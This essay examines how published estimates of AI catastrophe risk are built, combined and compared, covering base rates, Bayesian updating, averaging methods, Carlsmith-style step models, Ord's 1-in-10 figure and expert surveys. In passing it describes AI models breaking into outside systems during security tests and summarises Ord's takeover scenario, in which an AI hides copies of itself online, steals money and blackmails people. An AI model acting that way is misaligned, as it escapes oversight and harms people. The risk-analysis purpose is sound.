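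Suppose reactors have run for 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. In that time there were ten events that each had a 1% chance of leading to a meltdown and one that had a 10% chance. The expected number of meltdowns is 10 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.2, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. This estimate is above zero even though no meltdown occurred, and it is based on eleven observed events instead of a prior.

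In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. Such incidents could be precursors of something worse. To calculate a rate, a forecaster would need to know how many times a similar incident could have happened. Five break-ins in 500 tests would be a rate of 1%, while five in 5 million would be one in a million. Developers would therefore have to report the tests in which nothing went wrong too. Even then, a forecaster could infer little about ordinary use from security tests, where the AI is instructed to attack something. A rate measured on older models also may not apply to newer, more capable ones.

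The forecaster would also need a model of escalation to estimate how likely such an incident is to become a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers know which safeguards remain after a pump fails, and have records of how often many of them work. For AI, the equivalent would include the chances that the system keeps going after the break-in, that nobody notices in time, that people fail to shut it down, and that it can then do damage on a very large scale. With ten incidents a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of each one escalating gives a yearly risk of about 1%, while a 1 in 10 million chance gives a yearly risk of one in a million. Since the number of incidents is the same in both cases, almost all the uncertainty is in the chance of escalation.

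The model would also have to account for any weakness that the safeguards share. Jackson and colleagues add that near misses involving AI are poorly documented, so for now they are more useful for finding missing scenarios than for calculating a rate.

### From one harm to the total risk

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also models a single harm, the destruction of data by worms that people write with AI's help. Worms are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. GovAI describes this as one specific, narrow threat. The narrow scope makes the estimates easier to produce and check, but they leave out every other way AI could cause harm.

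Adding more models would not be enough to fill the gap, because their results cannot always be summed. One of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs. Its total includes some of the damage those gangs then cause, so adding it to the totals for the ransomware scenarios could count the same attacks twice. All nine scenarios also measure harm only in dollars, which cannot be added to a probability of extinction.

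An average also doesn't distinguish regular losses from rare catastrophes. Attacks that reliably cost $100 million a year have the same expected annual damage as a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme events, and recommend modelling those separately. A forecaster who did so could no longer rely on records of ordinary attacks, which contain few or no extreme cases.

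The available data are even less applicable to loss of control. The ransomware model starts from what criminals already do without AI and estimates how much AI would add. No such baseline exists for an AI that escapes human control, so a forecaster would have to estimate the whole risk instead of an increase. SaferAI plans to study loss of control with a more qualitative approach.

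## How published estimates combine the two methods

A forecaster who has both a base rate and a set of scenarios needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the inputs. For example, one common rule combines 0.12% and 20% into about 10%, while another gives less than 2%.

### Updating a base rate

One approach starts from the base rate and treats the details of the case as evidence. The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The forecaster multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio:

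new odds = old odds × P(evidence | catastrophe) / P(evidence | no catastrophe).

The ratio is how much more likely the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. If the base rate is 1% and the ratio is 10, the odds become 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

The absence of a warning sign is also evidence. Suppose a sign would appear 50% of the time before a catastrophe and 5% of the time otherwise. Seeing it has a likelihood ratio of 10. Not seeing it has a ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers the 1% estimate to 0.53%. A forecaster who counts the signs that appear but forgets the ones that don't will overestimate the risk.

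A detailed scenario is evidence of catastrophic risk only if a story that convincing would be harder to write in a world where AI is safe. If a good writer could produce one as easily in either world, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at the base rate.

The main danger is counting the same evidence twice. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise a probability of 1% to about 50%, since the odds go from 1 to 99 to 100 to 99. But if the first piece is a worrying test result and the second is a warning from an expert whose only evidence is that result, the warning adds nothing and the probability should stay at 9%. When two pieces partly overlap, the forecaster has to calculate the second ratio as if the first piece were already known. If that lowers the second ratio from 10 to 2, the probability is 17%.

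Adjusting a base rate may count the same evidence twice. For example, a forecaster might choose the arrival of more intelligent species as the reference class because AI could become more intelligent than people. Raising the estimate for that same reason would count it twice. A similar problem arises when a forecaster starts from an expert survey and adjusts the result for the usual arguments, because the experts had probably heard those arguments before they answered.

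### Pooling separate estimates

Pooling treats the figures as rival answers to one question and averages them. The 0.12% and 20% are the final medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI. Their arithmetic mean is 10.06%, and the geometric mean of their odds (0.0012 and 0.25), converted back to a probability, is 1.7%. Unequal weights change both results:

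| Weight on the 20% estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the estimates is right and the forecaster doesn't know which. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* illustrates this with two coins that must both land heads for a player to win. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player doesn't know which. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the average is 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking because it gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and a player who relied on it would turn the bet down.

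The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense when the estimates come from equally well-informed people who have each considered everything they know. Their errors should also be as likely to multiply the true odds by a given factor as to divide them by it. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling their estimates. If both groups see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe, the sceptics move to 1.2% and the concerned group to 71%, and the geometric mean of those odds corresponds to a probability of 15%. Pooling first and then updating the 1.7% also gives 15%.

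The arithmetic mean fails this test unless the weights change. Averaging the updated estimates of 1.2% and 71% gives 36%, but updating the pooled 10% gives 53%. If one of the two groups is right, 53% is correct, because the new evidence was more likely under the concerned group's view and the weight on that group should therefore rise from 50% to 73%.

A forecaster who uses the geometric mean also has to believe that people can tell tiny probabilities apart. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the mean would have been 0.17% instead of 1.7%. There is reason to doubt that people can make such distinctions, because in one survey, asking the public for odds instead of percentages cut their answers by a factor of 600,000.

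The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean depends on why the estimates differ. The arithmetic mean fits better if they rest on incompatible assumptions, such as a base rate that depends on AI being an ordinary invention and a scenario model that depends on it being a new kind of agent. If both are rough estimates of the same thing, the geometric mean is a reasonable default.

### Spreading uncertainty over the steps

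The coin example was a reply to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Bates (also published online under the name Froolow). Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if people develop AGI. Bates argued that forecasters should give a range of values for each step in an argument like Carlsmith's, and that doing so makes a low risk more likely than they think.

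Bates adapted Carlsmith's six premises by assuming that AGI arrives, dropping the 2070 deadline and adding a step to exclude cases in which people order an AI to cause extinction. Forty-two readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk gave a probability for each step, and 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. Bates took the method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

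| Summary of the survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate that ignores the spread of answers | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of their odds | 1.6% |
| Share of products below 3% | About half |
| Share of products at 50% or more | About 5% |

A smaller example shows why the mean and the typical case separate. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chances and independently of the others. There are 16 equally likely combinations:

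| Steps with a 90% probability | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.81%, but the mean is 6.25%, and about two-thirds of that mean comes from the single combination in the top row. One low step makes the product small, and a high step can't make up for it because multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged.

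This effect is real, but it doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is low. Someone who has to act without knowing which combination is true faces a 6.25% risk. The forecaster would get the same figure by giving each step its average probability of 50% and ignoring the spread, since 0.5<sup>4</sup> is 6.25%. In Bates's results, the drop from 9.6% to 1.6% comes entirely from using a different average.

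Much of the drop from 18.7% to 9.6% seems to come from mixing different people's answers. One commenter imagined two forecasters, Aida, who gives every step 10%, and Bjorn, who gives every step 99%. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, an average of 47%. If a computer instead draws each step from either of them at random, the average product is 2.6%, because most draws represent imaginary people who agree with Aida on some steps and Bjorn on others. Real forecasters tend to be optimistic or pessimistic for reasons that affect several steps.

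Bates accepted that this was the essay's biggest limitation and recalculated the results, keeping each person's answers together. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3%, though a few missing answers may account for part of the change. Bates thought errors of this size were tolerable when people's estimates already differ by factors of ten. But 17.3% is close to the 18.7% the analysis was meant to correct, so a reader who prefers the arithmetic mean has little reason to lower the estimate.

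Another objection is that the result depends on a model made only of required steps. The pattern reverses if the four uncertain events in the small example are alternative routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough. The mean risk is then 94% and the median above 99%, so the typical case is more dangerous than the average. A commenter raised this objection to Bates's survey, adding that a model made only of alternative routes would mislead in the other direction. Bates had looked for other models with a probability for every step and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. Merging some of the steps to leave four made very low risks less common but barely changed the geometric mean. That test still used a chain of required steps, so it doesn't answer the objection.

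The spread is more useful for deciding what to study. Apart from the deliberate use of AI to kill people, the step that best separated low totals from high ones in Bates's simulations was whether a power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity. The two kinds of respondent also disagreed most about this step. Non-experts gave people a roughly even chance of stopping such an AI, while self-described experts gave them about a one in four chance.

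### Checking one estimate against another

A forecaster can also make the two estimates separately and check them against each other. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 5%, then estimates from a list of routes that there is a 3% chance at least one of them leads to catastrophe. The two figures imply a 2% chance of a catastrophe that happens only by some unlisted route. If that seems too high, either the 5% is too high or the 3% is too low. If the direct estimate had been 2%, no figure for unlisted routes could reconcile the two estimates, because the total risk can't be lower than the risk from the listed routes.

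A forecaster can work backwards through a chain of steps from an estimate of the total risk. Someone who thinks the total risk is 1%, but accepts all of Carlsmith's original probabilities except the one for step 5, must believe that step 5 has a probability of about 8%, where Carlsmith gave 40%. The forecaster can then ask whether humanity would have a 92% chance of keeping control after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. That question is easier to argue about than whether the total risk is 1% or 5%.

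Averaging the two figures would hide any mistake that comparing them is meant to reveal. The comparison also requires that the two figures be reached independently. Bates's respondents gave overall estimates close to the product of the probabilities they gave for each step, but they, like the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises, may have calculated their overall estimates by multiplying those probabilities.

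Base rates provide a looser check. Freitas-Groff's range for extinction runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so only the most extreme totals would fall outside it.

### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next 100 years at 1 in 10, one of the best-known estimates. His reasoning combines surveys, history and scenarios.

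Ord started from a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord took this as a sign of what experts found plausible, not as a measurement of when such AI would arrive. Half the researchers also gave at least a 5% chance that the long-term effect of such AI would be "extremely bad".

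The chapter then describes how an AI might take control. The AI could hide copies of itself on the internet, take over millions of poorly protected computers, steal money, and pay or blackmail people to work for it. Ord offered this as one understandable pathway and did not assign probabilities to its stages. He also used historical cases to show that such a rise is possible. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each gained control of much of the world largely by persuading others to fight, and humans rose from a minor species to a dominant one. These cases do not give a base rate, because Ord did not count the would-be conquerors and clever species that failed.

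*Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?* quotes the passage that comes closest to a calculation. Ord began with "something like a one in two chance" that AI able to outperform humans in almost every task would arrive this century. If only AI of that kind could cause the catastrophe, his total estimate of 1 in 10 implies a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once it arrives. The surveys support the 1 in 2 figure, while the 1 in 5 rests on Ord's judgement of the arguments. A reader who keeps the 1 in 5 but now thinks such AI is almost certain to arrive this century would get a total of about 20%.

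Ord also warned that each figure in the book could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. He added that it doesn't take much evidence to move someone from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. That move requires a likelihood ratio of 11, or between three and four independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds. Moving from 0.12% to 20% requires a ratio of about 208, or nearly eight doublings.

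*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord doesn't seem to define exactly what "unaligned AI" covers in his 1 in 10 estimate. The chapter mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of AI, but it is hard to tell how much of either the estimate includes. It includes futures in which people survive but lose control, so Ord's estimate for extinction alone must be lower.

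In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of the book's numbers had moved far and that the changes in AI had not clearly raised or lowered the risk overall. The leading systems in 2019 had been game-playing agents trained to win, and the book's main scenario was about agents like these. Language models were not inherently agents, and they had learned a great deal about human values from human writing. Ord thought the remaining difficulty was making them care about those values. But he expected people to turn language models into powerful agents, as developers have since done. He said that competition between the world's largest companies had increased the risk, while new interest from governments had reduced it. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord said that AI had changed more than the other risks since the book.

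Ord did not attach a likelihood ratio to any of these changes. If the race between companies doubled the odds of catastrophe and better governance halved them, for example, the estimate would stay at 1 in 10. The estimate could also have changed quite a lot without changing the published figure, because Ord usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten. Both 5% and 20% would appear as 1 in 10.

### Four factors and a known total

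The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner give a formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* that looks more like a calculation from evidence than Ord's estimate does. (People often use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.) The formula has four inputs. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within some chosen period (p<sub>1</sub>). It takes over the main decisions (p<sub>2</sub>). Its goals conflict with human flourishing (p<sub>3</sub>). Or its goals start out well but go wrong later, and nobody can correct them (p<sub>4</sub>). The total is

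p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub> p<sub>2</sub> p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub> p<sub>2</sub> (1 − p<sub>3</sub>) p<sub>4</sub>.

The formula's two terms are the probabilities of separate routes to disaster, one for an AI that has bad goals from the start and one for an AI that goes wrong later. The formula adds them because no AI can follow both routes. Setting every input to 50% gives 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

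Experts supplied none of the four inputs. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for them, so they took totals from well-known people's public statements and chose inputs that roughly reproduced each one. They state plainly that the inputs are only illustrations and that readers should not attribute them to the people named. Three of their nine examples have similar totals:

| Person whose total the example matches | Stated total | p<sub>1</sub> | p<sub>2</sub> | p<sub>3</sub> | p<sub>4</sub> | Calculated total | Chance that AI takes over and stays benign |
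|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |

The last column is p<sub>1</sub> p<sub>2</sub> (1 − p<sub>3</sub>)(1 − p<sub>4</sub>), calculated from the same inputs. It shows how little a total reveals about the beliefs behind it. Many sets of four inputs give 20%, and they describe very different futures. The close match between the stated and calculated totals is not evidence for the formula, because the economists chose the inputs to make the totals match.

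The formula has no step for people recovering from a takeover by a misaligned AI, which implicitly sets that chance to zero. It also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. Superforecasters and the reviewers of Carlsmith's report have given probabilities for the steps in Carlsmith's model, which is similar.

None of this undermines the paper's main purpose, which is to examine how much risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth, and how much it should pay to remove that risk. But a reader who saw the table elsewhere could easily mistake it for the reasoning of nine experts. The totals also measure different outcomes. The superforecasters' 0.38% is the chance that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, whereas the formula also counts permanent disempowerment. The paper also wrongly describes Ord's figure as a probability of extinction.

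### Tools and agents

Public statements rarely explain why one expert puts the risk at 50% and another puts it near zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to find out. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and said how well they knew several AI safety concepts.

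The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters resemble a choice of reference class. Someone who sees AI as a tool is likely to compare it with earlier software and inventions, while someone who sees it as an agent is likely to compare it with a new species. Which class gives the higher estimate can depend on the type of mean used. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean for extinction is higher for new species than for inventions (6.7% against 3.9%), but the geometric mean is lower (0.52% against 2.8%).

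Respondents who knew less about AI safety were also less worried. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all pursue some of the same things, such as resources and survival. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

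Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risk was −0.23, so the two measures share only about 5% of their variation. The correlation may also arise because worried people read more about safety. When Field gave each participant a short text, some of which warned about AI, their views hardly changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

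About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and people with strong views may have been the most likely to reply. Only about 9% of respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. Field measured agreement with statements, not probabilities, so the survey can't show how much switching clusters would change anyone's estimate.

### The estimates side by side

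Most published figures differ in outcome, horizon and method all at once. In this table, "not stated" means that the figure came without that information:

| Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | Expert survey, then judgement of the arguments | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Six steps multiplied | 5% |
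| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | By 2070 | Not stated for the revision | Above 10% |
| Freitas-Groff, 2023 | Extinction | Fifty years from the arrival of superhuman AI | Base rates from six reference classes | 0.01% to 17% |
| Bates | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, if AGI arrives | No limit | Survey answers for six steps, mixed at random | 1.6% or 9.6%, depending on the average |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | Median; participants used both methods | 0.38% |
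| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | By 2100 | The same | 3% |
| Sceptical and concerned groups, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | Group medians; both used outside views and arguments | 0.12% and 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | Not stated | 5% (median) |
| Cappelen and colleagues, 2026 | Destruction of humanity, broadly defined | Thousands of years | Four layers of protection multiplied | At least 5% |
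| Geoffrey Hinton, as listed in *The Economics of p(doom)* | "Doom" | Not stated | Not stated | 50% |

Readers can recalculate only a few of these figures with different inputs. Carlsmith's original estimate, Freitas-Groff's range and the figure from Cappelen and colleagues come with the numbers used to calculate them. The others are mostly summaries of judgements, so a reader who wants to replace one assumption has to guess how much it affected the result.

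Two estimates can appear to disagree about risk only because they cover different periods. Carlsmith's 5% covers the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. At a constant yearly risk, that would grow to about 10% over 100 years, the same as Ord's figure. But the yearly risk from AI is unlikely to be constant. It might be close to zero before very capable systems exist, high for a few years after they arrive, and low again if people learn to control them. If most of the danger falls before 2070, Ord's 10% implies about twice as much risk over that period as Carlsmith's 5%.
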